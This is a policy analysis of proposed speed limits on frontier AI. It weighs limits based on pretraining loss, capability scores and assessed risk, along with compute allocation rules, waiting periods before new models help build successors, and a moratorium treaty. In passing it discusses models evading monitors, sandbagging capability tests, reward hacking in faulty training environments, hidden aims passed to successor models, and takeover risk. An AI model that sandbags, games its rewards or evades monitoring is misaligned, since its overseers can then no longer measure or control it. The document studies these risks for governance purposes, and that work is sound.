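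Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. One is that companies use different test sets and training data, so their losses can't be compared. They also cut text into tokens differently. One company's software might cut a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and another's into 200. If both models predict the file equally well, with a total loss of 200, the first company reports a loss of 0.80 per token and the second reports 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by bytes instead, which gives both models the same score. Microsoft could report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman calls that a special case. An industry limit would need a test set that none of the companies owned.

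Another weakness is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Text is never wholly predictable, so some error will always remain. On OpenAI's code, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23 per cent of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.50, but 55 per cent if it were 0.65. Limits spaced at equal steps in loss could therefore permit larger and larger gains in ability as models approached that minimum.

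Pachocki also concedes that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove accuracy. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of anything done after pretraining, including the reasoning training behind much of the progress since 2024. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's own curve, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

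### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman, who lead OpenAI, support the same measure for a broader reason in their statement of 30 November. Pachocki wants to wait until monitoring catches up, but Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would therefore keep some limit on how far AI exceeds people even after alignment succeeds. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on how well people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

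In a post accompanying the statement, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said he expected monitoring and alignment to constrain progress for now, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wanted AI to be. Pretraining loss is poorly suited to that decision because it ranks models against one another but not against people. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code, for example, does not show how far a model exceeds a programmer. Tests that people also take would suit the stated aim better.

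### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most serious is the omission Pachocki had admitted. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar problem with new AI laws almost two years earlier.

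IT之家 reports that Kaplan quantified the gap by comparing each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of ability into one number. The last two columns of the table apply a loss limit of 0.90 and, for comparison, an ECI limit of 140.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Loss limit of 0.90 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
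| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 but allows o3, which scores 12 points higher. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the public version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 12 points is about ten months of progress if the two scales are similar. Moving the limit would not help much. GPT-4o and o1 score 15.5 points apart but have practically the same loss, so a rule based on loss cannot distinguish them. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

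Kaplan's next objection is that companies could game the limit with almost no sacrifice, by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A company might, for instance, leave some kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them to the model afterwards. Pachocki's best evidence for using loss as the measure is that research teams have worked for years to improve it and have kept getting more intelligent models. But those teams were all trying to lower the loss, whereas companies under a limit would want to keep it high, and nobody has tested how well loss tracks capability under that incentive.

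He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A faulty environment rewards a model for scoring well by the wrong means, and the model may then behave the same way in real work.

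Anthropic's automated tests offer some support for preferring larger pretrained models. Misalignment scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its small model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The comparison covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan cautions that stronger models are also better at noticing tests. But noticing a test may not make a model score better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models prone to reasoning about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a ranking like Anthropic's may hold even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

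Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than press coverage suggested. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that the speed limit would not work, but Kaplan wants to add other measures to loss, and Pachocki never proposed loss as the only one. They disagree more about which stage of training to worry about. Pachocki worries about pretraining because it gives models new abilities that make them harder to monitor. Kaplan partly agrees. Stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than its predecessors at controlling what its written reasoning contains when told to. Kaplan hopes that independent monitors, strengthened as the models improve, can still catch specific misconduct such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

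### Several measures at once

Kaplan would track loss, the finished model's capabilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results, and companies would wait before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing AI's share of research work, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute.

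Each of these measures can catch risks that the others miss. Testing directly for evasion comes closest to addressing the concern behind Pachocki's milestone, because a model that can evade its monitors is dangerous whatever its loss. But a regulator using several measures must also decide what to do when their results conflict. In the table above, a rule that stopped any model over either limit would stop o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, while a rule that stopped only models over both limits would stop none of them. Companies would argue for the second rule, with some justification, because each measure is known to give wrong results at times. The first rule is the better choice for safety, although it would sometimes stop a model as unremarkable as GPT-4.5.

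### A ceiling on test scores

The ECI is the obvious candidate for the score of a finished model. It rests on the statistical model of Ho and colleagues, which adapts item response theory from educational testing. Each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) gets a difficulty and a slope, and each model gets an ability. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

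The statistical fit finds the values that best match all the known results together. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 would score 27 per cent, one at 150 would score 50 per cent, and one at 160 would score 73 per cent. Models at 190 and 200 would score 98 and 99 per cent, so this benchmark is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

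Benchmarks saturate quickly. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test from 2020, rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 to 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1. Around 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting the results. An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer because its maintainers can add harder ones, but someone must keep writing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

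The index detects the progress that loss misses. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A government could set a speed limit in points per year. If the ceiling rose by 7 points a year instead of the current 14, one year's progress would take two years. However, this calculation counts every point as equal, and the spacing of the points comes from the statistical model, much as with IQ. Ten points near the top may represent a larger change in the world than ten points lower down.

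The scores are also imprecise for frontier models, which are the ones a regulator would need to measure. Epoch AI gives o3 a public score of 147.1, with a 90 per cent interval from 145.3 to 148.5, a width equal to nearly three months of progress at the recent rate. For the later Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, the interval runs from 151.5 to 158.4, or nearly six months of progress. Under a ceiling of 155, its developer and a critic could disagree about whether the model was legal, and both positions would be consistent with the data.

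Companies could influence the result too. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and adds its own tests and independent leaderboards so that developers cannot simply choose their best scores. These precautions address companies that want high scores, but under a ceiling, a company near the limit would have a motive to score low and could train its model to do badly on the tests.

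The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. Inspectors would train the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out an ability it was hiding. They would also have AI auditors search the company's research for signs that the company had trained the model to do badly. The auditors would need access to nearly everything the company does. Further training also works best when inspectors know which ability to look for, and a model may sandbag without anyone at the company asking it to.

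A regulator would have to run the index itself. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, notes that Anthropic has published the results only as a chart, so readers must extract the values themselves. Private benchmarks are harder to game, but outsiders cannot check a score that depends on them unless the regulator holds the questions.

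Better testing cannot remove Aguirre's objection that a model must exist before anyone can score it, but testing unfinished versions at regular intervals would help. If the ceiling were 155, the company might have to stop training and seek permission once a version scored 150. The margin would have to exceed both the error in the score and the most the model could gain between tests. Even then, later improvements in tools could still push the model over the ceiling. Loss can serve as an early warning, because a company can forecast it before the training run and use the forecast to decide how often to test.

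The AI Futures Project proposes a more modest use for the index. It would restrict how companies divide their computation and use measured capability to decide when to tighten the restriction. The measurements would preferably include some private benchmarks and emphasize dangerous abilities. Under this scheme, a mistaken score would lead the regulator to set a slightly wrong allocation, which it could correct later, rather than to wrongly forbid a model or approve a dangerous one.

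### A ceiling on risk

Capability is still only a proxy for risk, since a very capable model under tight control may be safer than a weaker one that a company has connected to many systems and monitors poorly. The last of the AI Futures Project's four proposed options is therefore to limit the risk itself. Its illustrative rule allows each company at most a 1 per cent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, which here mainly means AI irreversibly taking power from people.

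The figure comes from a scenario. Development at full speed takes 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and it carries a 75 per cent chance of takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If the risks are independent and each month carries 1 per cent, the total is

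1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42 per cent,

which is close to the target. At full speed the same calculation gives about 2.5 per cent per company per month. The group expects less danger early on, so the maximum for the worst months would have to exceed 1 per cent.

A monthly limit on risk does not cap the total. If development under the rule took three years, the same monthly limit of 1 per cent would allow a total risk of about 66 per cent, and keeping the total to 40 per cent would require a monthly limit of roughly 0.5 per cent. Having more companies would also raise the total. A designer should therefore set a total for the whole period and divide it up. Otherwise, a rule meant to slow development would allow more risk the longer development took.

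The group itself calls the threshold of one per cent a month enormously high. It compares the threshold with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. One per cent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation rate, for a far worse event. The group set the threshold at what it thinks one country could achieve alone during a race. Even so, it doubts that companies could easily meet it. They might need plans for a model that turned out stronger than expected, or for one caught seeking unmonitored access to a data centre. Assessors would also have to believe that managers would follow those plans.

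Governments would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each company would make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its operations are safe enough. Each assessor would then estimate the company's risk over a specified future period. They must estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. The regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent a month and three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0 per cent. With equal weights, the average is 1.1 per cent, and the company must reduce its risk. If the most worried assessor's estimate counts for a fifth and the others for two fifths each, the average is 0.92 per cent, and the company may carry on.

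There is no record of past takeovers against which to check such estimates. Assessors would also need to agree on what they were predicting. A definition based on a late event, such as a billion deaths, is clear, but governments might have lost the power to act long before then. One based on an early event, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but harder to pin down. Existing reviews do not settle how to produce the estimates, since METR's published risk report contained no quantitative estimates of this kind.

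The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk limit the best of its options, because it rewards a company for slowing down only when doing so makes people safer. A fixed restriction on computation causes most of its delay while models are relatively weak, whereas a risk limit would slow companies most when the danger was greatest and the models could help most with safety research. A risk limit would also reward other precautions. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, it could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model, which a general slowdown might leave running. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even if these cost ten times as much to run.

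The same reliance on judgment makes the rule easy to corrupt. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press for higher ones to punish a firm it disliked. Someone could discover that an official had ignored a company's use of forbidden computation, but hardly anyone could prove that an estimate of 1.3 per cent should have been 0.8 per cent. Secrecy would make estimates even harder to check. When METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders could not retrace the reasoning.

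Even honest assessors might miss dangers that do not show up in one company's monthly figure, such as a rival stealing its model. The limit would also give companies little reason to fund safety research that produces results only years later. The group also worries that a poor version of the limit could displace rules that are harder to game. The group would therefore start with a pause or with restrictions on how companies use their chips, which auditors can check against records, and move to risk limits only after competent assessors have had time to practise.

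## Limiting the computation and the models used for AI research

Auditors can check how a company uses its chips more easily than they can estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe. A government could therefore limit how much computation goes into AI research, or which AI models may take part in it. Unlike a ceiling on training compute, either limit would slow the search for better algorithms and would apply continuously, including between large training runs.

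A company with less computation for research can also run fewer AI researchers. How much this would slow a company depends on how much of its progress now comes from AI.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

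METR's estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks, and the public version of the study relies largely on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for this, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

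According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, using a different method. Ord points out that the model Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and were never its main evidence. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the unpublished evidence.

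CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, a figure METR calls uncertain. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the difference, banning the use of AI to do research would reduce Anthropic's pace to 1.2, a cut of 40 per cent. If the new pace is only 1.4, the same ban would cut it by 23 per cent. These figures roughly indicate the most a government could slow development today by restricting this use of AI alone. The effect would grow if AI took over more of the work.

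METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A ceiling that only held training compute to its earlier growth rate would therefore have had no effect on the acceleration.

Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure. Those using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The gap between 12 and 2 could mean that people overestimate how much AI helps them. It could also mean that something else, such as the computation available for experiments, has a large effect on the pace of research, in which case limiting that computation would be effective. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computation, data or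 algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress within a year, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information and was not confident in the result.

Anthropic defended its redactions by saying that the missing evidence could help other developers go faster. McCandlish called the redactions the right decision, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. This is a good reason, but it would apply equally to any public oversight of a limit on research, because the figures needed to tell whether the limit was working are the ones a rival would most like to see.

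The study also tested a threshold Anthropic had set for itself. The company had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI let it make two years of research progress in one. Its August risk report put the speedup at less than 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from the company's private numbers, Rodriguez reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in its stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold. A measured speed is a poor trigger for a legal duty when the estimate is 0.03 below the threshold and the margin of error is many times larger than that gap.

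### Dividing up a company's chips

The AI Futures Project's allocation rule gives 70 per cent of a company's computation to customers, 25 per cent to published safety research and 5 per cent to capabilities. Because the rule fixes the resources that determine how fast AI develops, the speed itself does not have to be measured. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent on them would. On that assumption, the rule would have the same effect as reserving 90 per cent for customers and letting the company use the rest as it liked.

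The size of this cut depends on how companies use their computation now. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a detailed hypothetical example of a company under no restriction. The company uses 64 per cent of its computation for capabilities research and another 2 per cent to serve customers in ways that produce data for later training, for a total of 66 per cent. It uses 19 per cent to serve other customers, and the rest is used for filters against misuse and other research or sits idle. Going from 66 to 10 per cent would leave the company with less than a sixth of its former computation for improving models. The paper's example of a slowdown is milder, with 20 per cent for capabilities and 51 per cent for customers.

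Progress would probably slow by less than the cut in computation, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research computation, a 6.6-fold cut would make the same progress take 2.6 times as long. With a fourth root the factor would be 1.6, and with direct proportion it would be 6.6. The true relationship is unknown, and it affects the result more than whether the customer share is 65 or 75 per cent.

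The AI Futures Project tested the rule in its own forecasting model, starting from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. Most of the delay from such a rule comes early, while models are still relatively weak. In the square-root example, a stage that would have taken 12 months takes 31, adding 19 months, but a later stage that would have taken one month takes 2.6, adding only about seven weeks. To gain more time in the later stage, a regulator would have to reduce the capabilities share as the models improved.

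A company might get around the customer share by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models, counting this as serving a customer, and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. Demand might also be too low to meet the required share. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers use 21 per cent of the computation, including the 2 per cent that feeds back into training. If demand stayed there and customers had to account for 70 per cent of the computation the company ran, it could run only 30 per cent of its chips. It would have to leave the rest idle or cut prices to raise demand. Lower prices would spread AI through the economy faster, which some supporters of a slowdown would not welcome.

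### Publishing safety research instead of defining it

A minimum share for safety research seems to require defining safety research, and it is very hard to write a definition that a company could not exploit. Most projects improve safety and capability together. For example, training models on human feedback helped make them follow people's intentions and also made chatbots far more useful. The company will always know more about a project than the regulator, and would have a strong incentive to describe it as safety work.

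The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish all the research they do with the share of their compute reserved for safety. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would be worth $15 million to a company that kept the result secret, but only $4 million if every rival had it too. The company would run the experiment if it could keep the result secret, but not if it had to publish it. Under this rule, an auditor would only need to check that the research was published, which is much simpler than judging its purpose.

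The incentive is weaker for a company that can use a result better than its rivals can, perhaps because it has more chips. Publication also passes useful discoveries to companies in countries without a limit. The group accepts this for safety research. It recommends publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but would not have the United States do so alone.

Too much openness could also make the safety work worse. If a company had to release all the code behind each experiment, its researchers would study less realistic substitutes for its real models and methods to keep those from leaking. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers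 could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any advance in capabilities. The government would raise the share to 25 per cent once the arrangement was producing safety research and little else.

### A fixed cap on research computation

A percentage limit allows more computation as a company grows. A company that tripled its fleet from 500,000 chips could use 75,000 for capabilities instead of 25,000. A proposal from June 2026 would instead put a hard cap on the total computation each company may use for research and development. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rose with the amount they used. A separate limit on individual training runs would serve as a backstop in case a company disguised some of its research.

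The cap is meant for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually with capability and that society can adapt to, given time. The proposal addresses mass unemployment with a separate tax on the use of capable models, because jobs depend much more on how widely businesses use AI than on how fast research goes. The AI Futures Project's rule instead encourages wider use, since it moves chips from research to customers.

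Fixed caps and percentage limits also affect large and small companies differently. A firm with 20,000 chips could use only 1,000 for capabilities under the 5 per cent rule, while a cap of 25,000 chips would not affect it. Under a fixed cap, the leading companies would slow down and smaller ones would catch up, until several were working at the cap. A company could also try to get round a fixed cap by splitting in two, so the law would have to treat firms under common control as one. Splitting would gain a company nothing under a percentage limit.

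A cap on research computation can work only if discoveries need a lot of it, and the evidence suggests that many do not. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used to develop each one. Researchers could still have developed about half of them if limited to eight H100 chips, or to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Among the improvements that did take substantial computation, the amount doubled each year. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

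Those figures cover only the ideas that worked, but a research group also uses computation on ideas that fail. Rodriguez reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." A cap of 25,000 chips would allow about 3,000 eight-chip experiments at once, if nothing else were running. The AI agents that propose the experiments, write the code and read the results also need chips, as does training the next model. A cap would therefore reduce how many ideas a company could try, without preventing it from finding any particular one. This supports the expectation that progress would slow by much less than the cut in computation. A government that wanted to halve the pace might have to remove three quarters of research computation or more.

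### Restricting which models may do research

A government could limit the capability of the AI models used for AI research without restricting chips. The AI Futures Project would do this by requiring the models to be at least nine months old. A stricter rule would ban the use of AI in AI research altogether. The government could also set a maximum score for the models on a capability index such as the ECI, but it would then have to decide when to raise the limit.

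The three unreleased models behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Under a nine-month rule, Anthropic's researchers in October could have used only models that finished training by January, which excludes all three. The best public ECI score has recently risen by 14 points a year, or about 10 points in nine months.

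The rule affects a company more as its progress speeds up. If each model takes nine months to develop, the restriction has little effect, because the previous model becomes available about when the next one is ready. If new models arrive every month, researchers must work with one that is nine generations old. The AI Futures Project found that, compared with its allocation rule, this one permits faster progress at low capability and forces slower progress at high capability, which the group prefers. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research can also accept the rule, since they expect it to change little. The group also sees it as an advantage that the public would usually get to use a model before it was used in research, and that a model with hidden aims of its own would have to wait before it could sabotage research or pass those aims to a successor.

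Amodei proposes a similar but much shorter waiting period before a company may use a new model in research. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning the routine jobs companies have long used AI for, such as filtering data and writing code that makes chips run more efficiently. It is hard to say where between the two a law should draw the line. A waiting period avoids most of this difficulty because it regulates when a company may use a new model without restricting the kind of help the model provides. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

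Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for all developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, confirms both figures and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Amodei wants Congress to require the longer wait for models with significantly greater capabilities and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Ninety days is about a third of the AI Futures Project's nine months.

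### How much time the waits would add

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimates how long Anthropic's promised waits would delay AI development. He assumes that AI needs six more generations to pass the point at which its makers can no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, or 12 weeks. Under the same assumptions, the longer waits that Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months.

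Häggström chose these assumptions to favour Anthropic, and says that six generations may be far too many. The assumption that work stops during the waits is more generous still. During a wait, the company goes on using its previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work at the old speed is worth 9.3 days at the new speed, so the wait costs the company only 4.7 days. In general,

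delay = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model).

| Wait after each model | Six waits with no work done | Six waits, speed-up of 1.5 | Six waits, speed-up of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | 56 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 240 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| 9 months | 54 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Each new model probably speeds up research by a factor of less than 1.5 compared with the previous one. By METR's central estimates, the speed-up that AI gives Anthropic has risen from a factor of about 1.2 to 2. If four successive models contributed equally to this rise, each made research about 14 per cent faster, and a 14-day wait would set the company's research back by less than two days per model. The company could also use the wait for work it would have done anyway, such as testing the model and preparing it for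 release. If a company finishes a new model every month or two, waits of 60 or 90 days would overlap, and it could always work with a model that is two or three months old.

The waits would cause more delay if AI came to do nearly all the research and each model depended heavily on the one before it. That is the situation Amodei most wants to prevent, so a small effect today is not a decisive objection. The waits are also meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build another, and a fault they find in that time cannot yet have spread to its successor. METR's study took eleven weeks, which is within the range Amodei recommends for the law. Two weeks is very short for such a study, although evaluators already inside the company could start sooner.

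Amodei thinks a wait of two or three months would be wise but will not impose it on Anthropic while competitors carry on. Häggström also objects to this on moral grounds, replying that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei's rivals are not waiting. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its executives said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker. If Anthropic waited 90 days and Google did not, the leading models would still help build their successors at Google. A longer wait by one company would therefore do little to reduce the danger unless the others followed its example or a law required them to wait.

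### Deciding what counts as safety work

Anthropic reasonably exempts safety work from its 14-day wait. The newest model may be the best for finding security holes or monitoring other models, and researchers can hardly study it without running it. But the exemption requires the definition that the AI Futures Project tried to avoid.

The scope of a limit depends heavily on whether its wording refers to the aim of the research or its effect. Anthropic promises not to use a new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", whereas Amodei's proposed law would forbid using it to enhance those capabilities. Suppose that staff ask a new model to repair faulty practice environments for reinforcement learning in order to improve safety. Anthropic's promise seems to allow this, but the law might forbid it, because better environments would also make the next model more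 capable. Dean and Larsen also judge work by its effect, and would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot give a crisp definition, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as no company can get large gains in capability from permitted work.

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the nine-month rule, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It also suggests allowing AI to help with safety research only within the share of computation whose results the company must publish. That seems better, because a company that labelled capabilities work as safety research would have to publish the results.

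The rule must also specify when the waiting period starts and which models trigger it. If the period starts when training ends, the rule must also bar the company from using unfinished versions for research. It must also cover an old model that the company has recently retrained on a new model's outputs. If the wait applies only to significantly better models, such as those that gain 5 points on the ECI, a company could avoid it by releasing a series of models, each 3 points better than the last. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole, since the second model in the series would be 6 points ahead and trigger a wait.

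Outsiders could check some of this from records. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would log every use of its chips, including who ran a job, when, on which model and with what data. The log would also link each internal model request to any research jobs that followed from it. An auditor could then list every request the research staff made to a new model during its waiting period. The auditor would still have to judge what each request was for, but only for the requests on that list.

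The public would see less. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish how it had divided its computation, together with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An auditor would choose them at random, giving larger projects a proportionally larger chance. If a company had disguised capabilities work that made up a tenth of this category, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions concerned that work would be

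1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent.

If a disguised project made up only a fiftieth of the category, it would have a 45 per cent chance of appearing each time, and would almost certainly appear at least once over several months. Readers would then have to recognise it from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all the company's computation, that error is tolerable in their own example, where 20 per cent goes to capabilities. It is far too large for the AI Futures Project's rule, which permits only 5 per cent, because a hidden 6 per cent would more than double that amount. A stricter limit therefore needs better checks on what the chips are doing.

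Companies have so far let outsiders see less than these schemes require. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computation between capabilities and safety. Anthropic now says that embedded evaluators from several organisations will monitor that split. Zvi complains that, to protect their intellectual property, the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. METR has also pointed out that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. A law could remove that worry by giving auditors a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw.

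It would also give officials more power, which worries Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, and objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies, with their many lawyers, to end up writing the rules. The objection is weaker against a fixed waiting period than against most of the alternatives, because an official has little room to favour anyone when the rule is a number of days. It is stronger against the agency's power to extend the wait and against the safety exemption, since both would let an official decide case by case which company may go ahead.

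## Stopping frontier training altogether

In practice, a moratorium usually still involves some of these case-by-case decisions. Officials need not judge the purpose of a training run that nobody may carry out, but the moratorium needs a numerical threshold to define frontier training, and someone has to rule on any exceptions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design, a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours a halt. They describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

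### The ban and the bands below it

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors at the data centre, representing the United States and China, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. During training, the coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a stop if the model shows worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without telling the authorities.

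The lower limit is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners of larger clusters would have to register them and accept monitoring. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore enter the supervised range, but would take a long time to reach the prohibited one.

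The draft's definitions close two loopholes. Chips can perform less precise arithmetic faster, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

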